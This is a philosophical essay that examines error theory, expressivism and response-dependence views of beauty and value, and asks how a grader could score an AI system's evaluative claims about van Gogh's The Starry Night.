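J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) is the main source for error theory, which is usually compared with atheism. An atheist takes "God loves you" to be a genuine claim about the world, and thinks it is untrue because there is no God. Mackie wrote mostly about morality, but Morais's *Aesthetic Realism* (2009) quotes him as including beauty and artistic merit, since "much the same considerations apply to aesthetic and to moral values".

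Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, sets out the standard reading of Mackie's argument about moral obligation. A version for beauty would go like this:

1. To call a thing beautiful is to claim that it has an objective value, one that calls for a certain response whatever anyone happens to want or like.
2. Nothing has a value of that kind.
3. So nothing is beautiful.

Mackie's argument from queerness supports the second premise. He argued that objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe, because they would direct us to act regardless of our desires. We would also seem to need a special faculty to detect them. Mackie also asked what "because" could mean when we say that an action is wrong because it is cruel, given that the wrongness doesn't follow logically from the cruelty. This question is especially awkward for realists about beauty. They say a painting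 is beautiful because of its colours and brushwork, and many add that no law connects the two.

Mackie's second argument was from disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's arguments for the moral error theory*, he thought that people's different ways of life explain the variation in moral views better than the idea that some cultures have worse access to the facts.

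Morais gives two replies to the argument from queerness. The first is that a thing can be strange and still exist. Numbers, necessity and causation are also hard to explain by observation alone, and few people want to give them up. Mackie anticipated this reply. He believed most such notions have an empirical explanation, and he was prepared to reject any that don't. The reply therefore leaves the dispute unresolved, which is uncomfortable for anyone who needs necessity or numbers to do science.

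Morais's other reply is that the common-sense view isn't as strange as Mackie supposed, which would make the first premise false. This reply is more persuasive for beauty than for morality, because people can call a vase beautiful without thinking that its beauty requires anyone to do anything. Mackie himself said that people objectify aesthetic values less strongly than moral ones. He expected this to make an error theory of beauty easier to accept, but it seems to make it harder, because if people claim less when they call something beautiful, less of what they claim can be false.

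Berker doubts that Mackie was an error theorist in today's sense. By Berker's count, Mackie states 46 times that there are no *objective* values, but never that there are no moral values. If Berker is right, Mackie thought that values exist but depend on our concerns, and on that view some statements about beauty could be true. The stronger view, that all such statements are false, still has defenders.

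### What happens to "It is not beautiful"

If "The painting is beautiful" is false, as error theorists hold, then "The painting is not beautiful" should be true. Error theorists therefore seem to be criticizing the painting, or at least taking a side in a dispute among critics.

*Why formal objections to the error theory fail* (Streumer and Wodak, 2021) discusses the same problem in ethics. An error theorist says that "Lying is impermissible" is false. It seems to follow that lying is not impermissible, and so is permissible. But "Lying is permissible" is also a moral claim, so an error theorist has to call it false too. The theory therefore appears to contradict itself.

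Streumer and Wodak answer with an analogy to communities that used to classify things as spiritually pure or impure. We can deny that a house is spiritually impure without concluding that it is spiritually pure, because we don't think houses have either property. In the same way, an error theorist can say that lying is neither permissible nor impermissible. Hearers normally take "Lying is not impermissible" to suggest that lying is all right, since they assume every action is one or the other, but a speaker can cancel the suggestion by denying that assumption. Christine Tiefensee and Gregory Wheeler have disputed the analogy, and Streumer and Wodak defend it in *Do formal objections to the error theory overgeneralize?* (2023).

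Beauty is an easier case because hardly anyone thinks that everything is either beautiful or ugly. An error theorist can therefore mark "It is not beautiful" true and "It is ugly" false.

In another version of error theory, evaluative statements *presuppose* that there are objective values. A statement and its negation usually share their presuppositions. "Jill stopped falling" and "Jill didn't stop falling" both presuppose that Jill had been falling. Perl and Schroeder (2017), in *Attributing Error Without Taking a Stand*, use this to attribute the same mistake to a moral claim and its negation. Defenders of this version can then say that both are neither true nor false. Streumer and Wodak think this is less natural. "Barack Obama has supernatural powers" ascribes a property that nobody has, and it seems plainly false, while its negation seems plainly true.

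The views give these grades:

| Statement | Realism | Standard error theory | Presuppositional version, with a third mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is beautiful | True if it has beauty | False | Neither |
| It is not beautiful | True if it lacks beauty | True | Neither |
| It is ugly | True if it has ugliness | False | Neither |
| It is better than a beginner's copy | Almost certainly true | False | Neither |
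| The museum ought to lend it more often | True if there is such an obligation | False | Neither |

Error theory is hardest to accept when the theorist has to mark "It is better than a beginner's copy" as false. The theorist must also reject "The copy is better" and "They are equally good", but can still grant that van Gogh controlled the paint more skilfully, or that his picture does better by the standard most painters use. Even so, many people will be more confident that Bach's fugues are better than Budd's random notes than of any premise about what the universe contains, and rejecting the theory on that ground isn't obviously unreasonable.

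Standard error theory would also have an odd effect on scores. Excluding "The painting is anguished", which may not be an evaluation, the AI system's paragraph contains seven statements. An error theorist would pass only the three correct factual ones, for a score of 3 out of 7, or 43%. If the system had negated its three evaluative statements, it would score 6 out of 7, or 86%. It could raise its score further by denying the beauty of one painting after another. Each denial would be true on this view, and most readers would take it as a criticism of the painting.

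### What would the reference answer be?

Even if realists are right, a grader needs something to compare the statement with, and realism doesn't provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if moral facts don't depend on what we think, we could all be mistaken about them, so it is hard to have both objective moral facts and guaranteed knowledge of them.

A grader could use public opinion to judge whether *The Starry Night* is beautiful. In *The Ideal*, Moore suggested that anything a considerable number of people think beautiful probably has some beautiful quality, and that people disagree mostly because they attend to different qualities of the same object. But the grader needs a reason to think that opinion is a reliable guide to beauty. The canvas affects what a conservator sees, which is why the conservator believes that the painting is on canvas. If beauty has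 no causal role, as non-naturalists hold, then people's agreement can't be an effect of beauty. It could be an effect of the colours and shapes that the beauty depends on, but the grader would then need a further reason to think that the colours and shapes people enjoy are the ones that make a painting beautiful. Naturalists have less of a problem, since a natural property could affect people, but they have to say which natural property beauty is.

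Experts are another candidate. Evers (2019), in *Aesthetic properties, mind-independence, and companions in guilt*, observes that people don't withdraw a judgement of beauty when they learn that experts disagree, and that it would be bizarre to judge a thing beautiful after looking at it and finding it unattractive. Morais thinks this independence is compatible with realism. If ten friends told you a clearly red cube was brown, you wouldn't believe them, and the cube would still be red. But you could check the cube against a colour chart, and there is no such chart for beauty.

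People defer to experts more readily about artistic merit than about beauty. Evers cites Noël Carroll, who buys Stephen King's novels obsessively but judges him a worse writer than William Golding. This deference is one reason Evers, in 2019, thought realism more promising for artistic merit than for beauty. It also suggests that a panel of critics could supply a reference answer for "It is better than a beginner's copy", as an encyclopedia does for a date. The method would be much less reliable for less clear-cut cases, since critics disagree about whether the film *Boyhood* is a success and whether Damien Hirst is a charlatan.

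Experts could tell someone grading "The museum ought to lend it more often" how travel affects the paint and how many more people would see the picture. A utilitarian naturalist could treat these facts as evidence of whether the statement is true. A non-naturalist would need them too, but would still have to judge whether they create an obligation.

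## The view that evaluative statements express attitudes

Expressivists think that someone who calls *The Starry Night* beautiful is expressing a response to the painting, much as people do when they gasp or applaud, rather than describing it. On this view, the statement, like applause, can't be graded as true or false. Realists and error theorists both read the statement as a claim about the painting, but differ over whether such claims are ever true.

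The best-known early version is emotivism. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer argued that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states nothing more than "You stole that money". The word "wrongly" only expresses disapproval, as a tone of horror or exclamation marks would. On his view, "Stealing money is wrong" has no factual content, so it is neither true nor false. Schroeder (2012), in *Frege–Geach problem*, says that for Ayer "wrong" works more like "dammit" than like "common". Ayer thought that "beautiful" and "hideous" work the same way.

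Unlike an error theorist, Ayer can't grade "It is not beautiful" as true, so on his view an AI system that denies that paintings are beautiful is no closer to the truth than one that says they are. Similarly, he thought that "There is a god" was nonsense and that the atheist's denial was therefore nonsense too.

### Expressing a feeling and reporting one

On Ayer's view, calling *The Starry Night* beautiful expresses the speaker's liking for it without reporting that liking. "It is beautiful" therefore doesn't mean "I like it", which is a factual claim about the speaker. Ayer illustrates the difference with boredom. "I am bored" is a statement, and it is true if the speaker is bored. But people can also express boredom by their tone and gestures while talking about something else, without stating that they are bored.

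Ayer argued that value judgements don't report approval, because people can say without contradicting themselves that they sometimes approve of bad things, or that most people approve of something that isn't good. "Most people love it, but it isn't beautiful" seems equally consistent, so calling something beautiful can't mean that most people love it.

He allowed that the same words are sometimes used descriptively. "That is wrong" can mean that the conduct offends the moral sense of a particular society, which is an ordinary sociological claim. An AI system's "It is beautiful" might similarly mean that people generally consider the painting beautiful, and a grader could check that against surveys. The grader would have to work out from the context which use was meant.

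Ayer also assumed that we can separate the fact a sentence states from the feeling it expresses. An early reply, *Moral Positivism and Moral Aestheticism* (1938), replaces his word "stealing" with "taking", arguing that Ayer wasn't entitled to a word that already condemns the act. This objection is fair, and it applies to much writing about art. A critic who mentions van Gogh's "masterly" brushwork is describing and praising it at once, so a grader who splits an answer into separate claims may find no neutral claim there to check.

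### What speaks for it

Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), gave a better argument for the view than Ayer did. He held that goodness must have a kind of "magnetism", meaning that recognising something as good gives a person a stronger tendency to act in its favour. Learning that a majority approves of the thing need not have that effect. Stevenson concluded that the main use of "good" is to influence people's attitudes, and he likened the difference between older theories and his own to the difference between "describing a desert and irrigating it".

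The link to motivation is somewhat looser for beauty. A museum guard might sincerely call a picture beautiful years after it stopped moving him, though it would be odd to call a vase beautiful and have no inclination to look at it or to stop someone smashing it. An expressivist can plausibly reply that the guard is expressing a settled attitude rather than a passing feeling, but this means giving up Ayer's comparison with exclamation marks.

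The other major attraction is that the view requires no evaluative properties in the world, only things like paintings, people, and people's attitudes. Expressivists can therefore accept Mackie's argument from queerness without adding that everyone who prefers Bach to random notes has made an error. Stevenson imagined critics who wanted a truth about goodness to guide them. He asked what this truth was supposed to be about, and said that he could find no indefinable property of the kind they had in mind.

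Ayer based his emotivism on a different premise, that a statement which isn't true by definition is meaningful only if experience could verify it. Later expressivists don't need this premise, which is a poor reason for emotivism because "the photon still exists" seems meaningful even after the photon has passed beyond any possible observation.

The view also offers an account of disagreement. Ayer accepted that people never really dispute about value. In his view, they argue about facts, hoping that agreement on the facts will bring agreement in feeling, and if it doesn't, they give up and resort to abuse. Stevenson thought a real dispute remained, which he called disagreement in interest. Suppose one friend wants to go to the cinema and another to the symphony. The first mentions that Garbo is on at the Bijou, and the second that Toscanini is conducting an all-Beethoven programme. Either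 fact might change the other person's mind, but neither is evidence for a further fact about where they should go.

This fits Ann and Ben's disagreement about the yellow of van Gogh's stars. Stevenson can say that they have opposed attitudes, and that Ann may still win Ben over with her enthusiasm, without supposing that either of them is missing something.

An AI system may have no attitudes to express. This is a bigger problem for Ayer's account than for Stevenson's, because Stevenson treated emotive meaning as a tendency that a word acquires through the history of its use. "Old maid" and "elderly spinster" describe the same woman, but "old maid" is insulting even if the speaker intends no contempt. Calling a painting "beautiful" could likewise recommend it to a reader, whether or not the system that produced the word feels anything.

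### The Frege–Geach problem

Now consider this argument:

1. If the painting is beautiful, it deserves a place in the museum.
2. The painting is beautiful.
3. So it deserves a place in the museum.

The argument is valid. But a person who finds the painting hideous can accept the first premise, so "beautiful" doesn't express admiration there. If the word gets its meaning in the second premise by expressing admiration, its meaning seems to change between the premises. The argument would then be invalid, like an example in *The Frege-Geach Problem*: Barclays is a bank, banks are the shores of bodies of water, so Barclays is the shore of a body of water.

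In *Assertion*, Geach (1965) took from the logician Gottlob Frege the underlying principle that a proposition can have the same content whether or not anyone asserts it. Geach imagined a father who reasons that if doing a thing is bad, then getting your little brother to do it is bad; tormenting the cat is bad; so getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad. For the argument to be valid, "bad" has to mean the same thing all four times, yet the father isn't condemning anything in the first premise. According to Duarte d'Almeida (2016), in *Geach and Ascriptivism*, Geach had already made the point in 1960. John Searle independently made much the same objection.

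Schroeder (2008) points out in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* that "good" behaves just like "green" in questions, negations, and sentences such as "Max hopes that this is good", as well as in conditionals. The user who asks an AI system "Is it beautiful?" isn't praising the painting, but "It is beautiful" answers the question.

R. M. Hare replied in 1970 that everyone faces a version of this problem. "This is green" and "This is not green" are true in different conditions, but "green" has the same meaning in both because it contributes to both in the same way. Perhaps "beautiful" likewise makes the same contribution to every sentence it appears in, even though only some of those sentences express admiration. Hare's reply shows that the problem does not yet refute expressivism, but expressivists still have to explain what this contribution is and why it makes the right arguments valid.

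Simon Blackburn's first proposal was that a conditional expresses an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. The first premise about the painting would express disapproval of admiring it without favouring a place for it in the museum. Someone who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion then has a combination of attitudes that they themselves disapprove of.

Wright objected in *Misunderstandings Made Manifest* (1989) that, on Blackburn's account, a person who accepts the premises of a moral argument and rejects its conclusion is guilty only of a moral shortcoming, when the failing is logical. Mark van Roojen sharpened the objection in 1996. Suppose the first premise is replaced with "It is wrong to admire the painting without favouring a place for it in the museum". On Blackburn's account this expresses the same disapproval as the original conditional, so the new argument should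 be valid too. It isn't, because that combination of attitudes might be wrong for an unrelated reason, such as a promise to the donor, even though the painting doesn't deserve a place. Schroeder thinks this defeated the whole approach. Blackburn later changed the account, and Wright cites Bob Hale's argument that the new version gives up the idea that moral "assertions" express attitudes.

Allan Gibbard started from plans, which can be inconsistent in much the way beliefs can. *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, by Schroeter and Schroeter, describes how he uses this to build a logic for plans that mirrors the logic of belief. Morton's *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment* explains Gibbard's main device, the hyperstate. This is an imaginary, consistent extension of a person's present state of mind, with a belief about every question of fact and a plan for every possible contingency. A claim follows from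 what the person accepts if they would accept it in every such extension.

Suppose, as a simplification, that calling the painting beautiful expresses a plan to admire it, and that saying it deserves a place expresses a plan to give it one. There are then four possibilities:

| Complete plan | Fits premise 1? | Fits premise 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Admire it and give it a place | Yes | Yes |
| Admire it and give it no place | No | Yes |
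| Don't admire it, but give it a place | Yes | No |
| Don't admire it and give it no place | Yes | No |

Only the first plan fits both premises, and it includes giving the painting a place, so the conclusion follows. This improves on Blackburn's proposal because a person who accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion has inconsistent plans.

### What the repairs cost

The "don't" in that table conceals a difficulty, which is easier to see with "The museum ought to lend it more often". Suppose that Ann would express this judgement if she favoured lending. Compare three other things that might be true of her:

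- Ann doesn't think that the museum ought to lend it. (She doesn't favour lending it.)
- Ann thinks that the museum ought not to lend it. (She favours not lending it.)
- Ann thinks that it is not the case that the museum ought to lend it. (?)

In the last case Ann may think that lending is optional. That is a definite opinion, so it is more than the lack of an attitude, but it isn't opposition to lending either. Expressivists have generally added a new attitude to account for it, something like tolerance of not lending. But they then need to explain why tolerating one thing is inconsistent with favouring its opposite. Two contradictory beliefs are inconsistent because they are the same attitude towards contradictory contents. Expressivists can't use that explanation here, because tolerating and favouring are different attitudes.

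The same difficulty arises with "and", "was", "possibly" and many other expressions. Schroeder says that Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, who openly accept the consequence, end up with thousands of kinds of attitude even for relatively simple moral sentences. They and Gibbard argue that every theory has to assume something similar at some point. Schroeder replies that all factual sentences, however complicated, express a single attitude, belief.

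The negation problem may be less serious for statements about beauty than for statements about obligation. *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* attributes the difficulty to how "required", "permitted" and "forbidden" relate to each other, and argues that "good" escapes it in certain contexts. If so, "beautiful" might escape it too, since it doesn't obviously belong to such a trio.

Expressivists also cannot confine their theory to evaluative language. "It is beautiful or it is out on loan" joins an evaluation to a factual statement, and "or" presumably means the same there as in "It is on canvas or on wood". An expressivist account of "or" therefore has to work for both sentences, so expressivists need an unusual theory of ordinary factual statements too.

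Some philosophers now prefer hybrid theories, which hold that an evaluative word both describes a thing and conveys an attitude, as an insult does. A grader could then check the descriptive part. But hybrid theorists disagree about whether that part is the same for every speaker, and they still have to explain how complex sentences get their meanings.

These arguments make expressivism look like an unpromising theory of how evaluative language works, though they don't prove it false. "Beautiful" combines with other words exactly as "rectangular" does, and the simplest explanation is that both words describe things. This doesn't favor realism in particular, because error theorists also think that "beautiful" describes things, as do those who think it describes how people respond.

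### Getting the word "true" back

"It's true that the painting is beautiful" is good English, but Ayer had to treat it as a confusion. Blackburn's later programme, which he called quasi-realism, aims to show that people who start from an expressivist account can talk this way without confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* recommends thinking of it as a programme rather than a position. Schwarz quotes David Lewis as saying that a successful quasi-realist would have "earned the right to echo everything the moral realist says".

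Deflationism gives expressivists a quick way to call evaluative statements true, at least in a thin sense, because it lets anyone who is willing to call a painting beautiful also call the statement that it is beautiful true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* accordingly defines non-cognitivism, the family of views that includes expressivism, as denying that moral statements can be true or false in any *substantial* sense. This leaves open whether they can be true in the thin sense.

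The thin account of truth doesn't also solve the Frege–Geach problem, although several philosophers in the 1990s hoped it would, since a sentence that can be true can presumably serve as a premise. Schroeder points out that one can state the entire problem without using the words "true" or "false". The expressivist must still explain what "beautiful" means after "if", and calling the sentence true doesn't explain it. *Minimalism and quasi-realism* argues against Blackburn that someone who accepts the thin account of truth and isn't an expressivist has no difficulty with unasserted sentences, so expressivism seems to create an avoidable problem.

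If calling a statement true adds nothing to it, as the thin account holds, then calling it a fact probably adds nothing either, and "It is a fact that the painting is beautiful" is just another way of praising the painting. The thin account could also extend to "property" and "believes", as in "The painting has the property of being beautiful" and "Ann believes that it is beautiful". An expressivist could even say that "It is beautiful" corresponds to the fact that it is beautiful, and mean only that it is beautiful. The expressivist would then accept every sentence the realist accepts, including the correspondence theorist's definition of truth, and it is hard to say what they would disagree about. In 2004 James Dreier called this the problem of creeping minimalism, "minimalism" being another name for the thin account.

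Dreier's own solution was to compare how each side explains evaluative thought. To explain what it is for Ann to think that the painting is on canvas, we have to mention canvas. A realist thinks that we must likewise mention beauty to explain what it is for her to think the painting beautiful. An expressivist explains this thought by her admiration and what it leads her to do, and mentions beauty only when praising the painting too.

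As it stands, this doesn't separate expressivists from error theorists, who don't believe in beauty either. Simpson (2020), in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism*, considers Dreier's answer almost correct, and argues that the difference is whether representation is part of the explanation. An error theorist explains Ann's thought as representing the painting as having a certain property, while an expressivist explains it without appealing to representation. This seems the most promising answer, but it works only if "represents" and "explains" are given more than a minimalist reading. An expressivist who read those words minimally too would have no way left to state the disagreement.

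### The grader takes a side

Under Ayer's theory, "It is beautiful" is neither true nor false, so a grader should leave it out, as *VERISCORE* does with opinions. The grader can still check the facts that a critic offers in support. If an AI system praises the way the paint sits on the wood, but the painting isn't on wood, the grader can mark that claim false regardless of how anyone feels about the painting.

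A quasi-realist grader can mark "The painting is beautiful" true, but has to admire the painting to do so sincerely, so marking the statement true is a way of calling the painting beautiful. A deflationist could correctly reply that marking "It is on canvas" true is likewise just a way of asserting that it is on canvas. But a grader who knows nothing about painting can copy the medium from the museum's record, and two graders who disagree about the medium can have the painting examined. Two graders who disagree about its beauty might overlook nothing in the painting and still have opposite attitudes. Each can call the other mistaken, but on this view doing so is another way of expressing the attitude they already had.

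This affects the scores. If we leave out "The painting is anguished", as before, the paragraph about *The Starry Night* has four factual statements, three of them right, and three evaluative ones. A grader who admires the painting, thinks it better than a beginner's copy and wants it to travel more would give the paragraph 6 out of 7, or 86%. A second grader, who shares the first two attitudes but thinks the painting should stay in New York, would give it 5 out of 7, or 71%. A third, who dislikes the painting and wants it to stay in New York but prefers it to the copy, would give it 4 out of 7, or 57%. All three agree about the facts, so the 29-point range comes entirely from their attitudes.

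All three graders pass "It is better than a beginner's copy", and almost any other grader would too. In a table of results, this agreement would look just like their agreement about the date, but according to expressivism it shows only that they have similar taste.

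## The view that evaluative statements describe the responses of minds

One could also explain the graders' agreement by saying that "It is better than a beginner's copy" was about people's taste all along. On this family of views, "It is beautiful" describes the painting by its effect on certain minds, much as "boring" describes a lecture. The general form is:

x is beautiful if and only if judges J, in conditions C, would respond to x with R.

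R is usually some kind of pleasure, and C covers things like good light and enough time to look. The correspondence theory needs no change, since the fact that the judges would respond this way makes the statement true. The painting can be beautiful even while it sits in a crate, because the statement is about how the judges would respond if they saw it under C. The same form can cover obligations. Perhaps the museum ought to lend the painting more often if and only if informed and impartial people would approve of its doing so.

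In *Aesthetic Antirealism*, Cooke (2003) classes response-dependence as a "modest" realism because the truth depends on what the judges would feel, not on what they actually feel. The main difficulty is choosing J.

### The speaker

According to simple subjectivism, an evaluative statement describes only the speaker's own response. Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), states the case for this view before opposing it. On this view, only one of a thousand different opinions about a matter of fact is true, but a thousand different feelings about the same object can all be right, since a feeling "has a reference to nothing beyond itself". Looking for the real beauty of a thing would then be as pointless as asking whether a food is really sweet or bitter when it tastes different to different people.

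We would grade Ann's statement that *The Starry Night* is beautiful by asking her whether she enjoys it, and perhaps by watching whether she goes back for another look. If she is sincere, the statement is almost certainly true.

This view makes it hard to see how anyone could disagree with Ann when she calls a painting beautiful. If she means that she enjoys it and Ben means that he doesn't, his "No, it isn't" is as out of place as answering "I'm cold" with "No, I'm warm". A subjectivist can borrow Stevenson's idea that people with opposed attitudes disagree even when their statements are compatible. That explains why Ann and Ben keep arguing, but not why Ben thinks her statement is false.

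Contextualism holds that the speaker's standard, not her feeling at the moment, determines what she asserts. Ann can then be wrong, for instance because she is tired or has seen the painting only on a bad postcard. A contextualist can also say that people in a conversation often assume a shared standard, so that Ann claims the painting is beautiful by *our* standard and Ben denies it. This explains how people with similar tastes can disagree. If it becomes obvious that their tastes differ, though, both should claim only that the painting is "beautiful to me", and people often don't. Truth relativism tries to explain these cases differently.

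### Most people

Suppose instead that J is the majority. A grader could run a survey, and Ann and Ben would disagree again, because they would make incompatible claims about the same population.

If "beautiful" means "enjoyed by most people", the majority can never be wrong about beauty, which is a problem for this view. Suppose 510 out of 1,000 adults enjoy a painting. If 20 of them stop enjoying it, the painting is no longer beautiful, even though it has not changed. Critics also often say that most people fail to see how beautiful a picture is, and on this view they would be contradicting themselves.

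Specifying the conditions under which people respond helps a bit. Hume points out that we call the colour an object shows to a healthy eye in daylight its true colour, even if colour exists only in the senses. Similarly, most people's opinion of *The Starry Night* could be mistaken if they had only seen it on mugs. But on this view, a majority that had looked at it properly still couldn't be mistaken.

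The view that evaluative statements describe people's responses seems acceptable for food. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who know about food know what will please a certain kind of palate, and most people could not be wrong about that. The entry argues that beauty is different, because we don't think correctness about beauty depends on what most people like.

### Qualified critics

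Hume thought that most people have some defect that prevents them from judging art well. In his view the true standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics who have five qualities:

- Delicacy, which lets them notice small ingredients in a mixture.
- Practice in the particular art, including several looks at the same work.
- Experience of comparing works of different kinds and quality.
- Freedom from prejudice.
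- Good sense, to understand how the parts fit together and how well the work serves its purpose.

Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. People laugh at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. We could test a critic of painting in a similar way, for example by asking which patch of sky a restorer has repainted.

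The key proves that the kinsmen noticed something real, but not that the wine was good or that leather made it worse. So the test identifies people who notice more than the rest of us, but we need a further argument to show that their pleasure should count for more.

The view also risks circularity. If we choose judges because they admire beautiful things, we must already know which things are beautiful. Hume raises the problem himself, and answers that whether someone has the five qualities is a question "of fact, not of sentiment". This is a good answer for much of his list. We can check a judge's record of practice and comparison, and we can reduce prejudice by hiding the artist's name.

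Hume says the best way to confirm a person's delicacy of taste is to appeal to models that nations and ages have agreed in admiring. This needn't be circular, since it is a historical fact that Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later. But it means that the test of time partly sets the standard that critics were supposed to set.

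Moral reactions are harder to handle. Hume's unprejudiced critic adopts the viewpoint of a work's original audience, and so makes allowances for ancient princesses who fetch their own water. But Hume counts the inhumanity of some of Homer's characters as a real blemish in the poems. Whoever picks the panel therefore has to decide which of a critic's moral reactions are prejudices, which looks like a moral question.

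Philosophers also disagree about the critics' role. Walden (2023), in *Legislating Taste*, reads Hume as saying that good critics detect qualities that are there anyway, as the kinsmen detected the key. Others, including Paul Guyer, think the critics help to create the standard. A unanimous panel could still be wrong if critics only detect beauty, which is close to realism, but a panel in ideal conditions couldn't be wrong if beauty consists in their responses. Hume's essay seems to fit a mixed reading best, in which the critics detect the painting's qualities and its beauty consists in the power of those qualities to please them. Hume says that beauty isn't in objects, but that objects have qualities "fitted by nature to produce those particular feelings".

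Even perfect critics may not agree. Hume accepts that some differences in taste are blameless, because they come from temperament, age or country. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at any age. If half of a fully qualified panel loves *The Starry Night* and the other half prefers calmer pictures, the panel has no joint verdict. If J means all the critics, "It is beautiful" is then false, and so, presumably, is "It is ugly". A grader might prefer to mark both statements neither true nor false. One could also divide the critics by temperament and say that the painting is beautiful to one group and not to the other, but then Ann and Ben's problem recurs between experts.

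Some comparisons would still hold. Hume thought that calling the poet John Ogilby Milton's equal was like claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. "It is better than a beginner's copy" is presumably a comparison of the same kind, so it can count as true under his theory even if the painting's beauty remains unsettled.

### Everyone

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Immanuel Kant held in his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) that a judgement of taste has two essential features. It rests on a feeling of pleasure, which distinguishes it from ordinary factual judgements, and it demands agreement from everyone, which distinguishes it from a report of what one happens to like.

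Kant's example of the merely agreeable is Canary wine. If Ann likes it and Ben doesn't, neither thinks the other has made a mistake. But someone who calls a thing beautiful speaks of beauty "as if it were a property of things", and criticises people who disagree. Kant also thought that our pleasure in wine is connected with desire, while pleasure in beauty is "disinterested", meaning roughly that it isn't based on a desire and doesn't produce one by itself. Since people's desires vary so much, a pleasure that doesn't depend on them is a better candidate for one everybody could share.

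One way to make sense of the demand is to let J be all human beings. Walden reconstructs an argument along these lines, which applied to Ann and Ben goes:

1. A person will judge a thing beautiful just in case it produces a certain mental state in them under favourable conditions. For Kant, this is pleasure in the free play of imagination and understanding.
2. Ann is entitled to assume that everyone is alike in whatever produces this state.
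3. So if the painting produces it in her, she can infer that under favourable conditions it would produce it in Ben.
4. So she is entitled to expect Ben to agree that the painting is beautiful.

The second step is the weak one. Whether people are alike in this respect is presumably a question for psychology, and a single person who looks carefully and feels nothing would be a counterexample. A Kantian can reply that the conditions can't have been favourable for that person. But if the only evidence for this is the person's disagreement, nothing could count against the claim that the painting is beautiful.

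The argument also falls short because it shows at best that Ben *would* agree, whereas Kant says that he *ought* to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses what kind of "ought" this is, since a grieving person might fail to enjoy a great work without doing anything wrong. It suggests that people ought to agree because their judgement would otherwise be incorrect. That seems to describe how people think about beauty, but it changes the general form to "judges J *ought* to respond to x with R". A survey, a brain scan or a panel can't establish on its own that judges ought to respond in a certain way. We would return to something like the realist's idea that a beautiful thing merits our pleasure, and we would still need a way to check it.

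Walden raises a different objection, based on an imagined conversation about *The Marriage of Figaro*. After a long discussion, someone who is obviously a sensitive judge of opera says that Salieri's *Tarare* is just as great, and we then learn that this person lacks a certain layer of neural tissue. If the opinion mattered only as evidence of how people in general respond, it should immediately lose its force. Walden thinks it wouldn't, and proposes that calling something beautiful is like putting forward a motion in a club that is still working out its standards. On this view, the statement doesn't report anyone's responses, and a grader who marked it "true" would presumably be endorsing the proposal.

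### One place or two

Suppose that Ann says *The Starry Night* is beautiful, and that all the findings in this invented table hold:

| Judges whose response counts | Finding | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | She enjoys it | True |
| Most adults | 45% enjoy it after a proper look | False |
| Qualified critics | All of them enjoy it | True |
| All human beings | Ben, who looked carefully, doesn't enjoy it | False |

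Nobody needs to dispute any of the findings for the grade to change from row to row.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *2-Place and 1-Place Words* offers a neat way to state what is going on. It begins with old pulp-magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman. The artist, Fred, assumes that the monster will find her attractive, because she just *is* attractive. Yudkowsky's diagnosis is that Fred treats a function of two arguments as if it had only one. With beauty in place of attractiveness, the two versions are:

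- Beauty: Admirer, Object → [0, ∞)
- Beauty: Object → [0, ∞)

The two-place version of beauty takes an admirer and an object and returns a number, zero or higher, while the one-place version takes only the object. Asking how beautiful a painting is without specifying an admirer would be like asking whether a building is on the left side of the road without specifying which way you are travelling.

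We can get from the two-place version to a one-place version by filling in the admirer. Programmers call this currying, after the mathematician Haskell Curry. For example, plus(2, 3) = 5. If we fill in only the 2, we get a new function that adds 2 to whatever comes next, so it turns 3 into 5 and 7 into 9. In the same way, filling in Ann gives a function, Beauty_Ann, that takes only objects. Suppose that:

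- Beauty_Ann(*The Starry Night*) = 8
- Beauty_Ben(*The Starry Night*) = 3

Ben can accept both lines, and so could the monster. The numbers depend on Ann and Ben, but whether the lines are true doesn't depend on who assesses them.

Yudkowsky adds that Fred's function can be defined without mentioning Fred, using only features of the person he is looking at. That Fred uses this function is then a separate, empirical fact. This helps with an old worry about response-dependence, whether the painting would stop being beautiful if everyone's taste changed. It would if "beautiful" refers to whatever function people are using at the time, but not if it refers to the function we use now, which would still return 8 even after we had all stopped caring about it.

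However, there may be no short definition. If no useful laws relate a painting's colours and shapes to its beauty, the only way to find the value of Beauty_Ann may be to show Ann the painting.

The distinction also does not settle which function a speaker's word refers to. "It is beautiful" might refer to Ann's own function, the majority's or the critics', and the notation can express any of these. If Ann's word refers to her function and Ben's to his, they are again not disagreeing.

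The essay also does not prove that beauty is a relation between an object and an observer. Fred is wrong about what the monster likes, but a realist about beauty can accept that and still say that the monster judges beauty badly.

### When the speaker is a language model

Choosing the judges is harder when an AI system writes "It is beautiful", because the default judge, the speaker, may have no responses at all. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that first-person or emotional wording doesn't establish that there is a subject having experiences, though it leaves open whether artificial consciousness is possible. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) lists an example of such wording attributed to Google's Gemini: "Yes, I absolutely experience qualia when I eat pizza!" (Qualia are the felt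 qualities of experience.) Gemini doesn't eat pizza, so that statement is false whether or not machines can be conscious.

Under simple subjectivism, if a system feels no pleasure, "It is beautiful" is false whenever the system writes it, and "It is not beautiful" is true. Grading by this view, as by error theory, would reward the system for denying that paintings are beautiful, which is a good reason not to read the sentence as being about the system.

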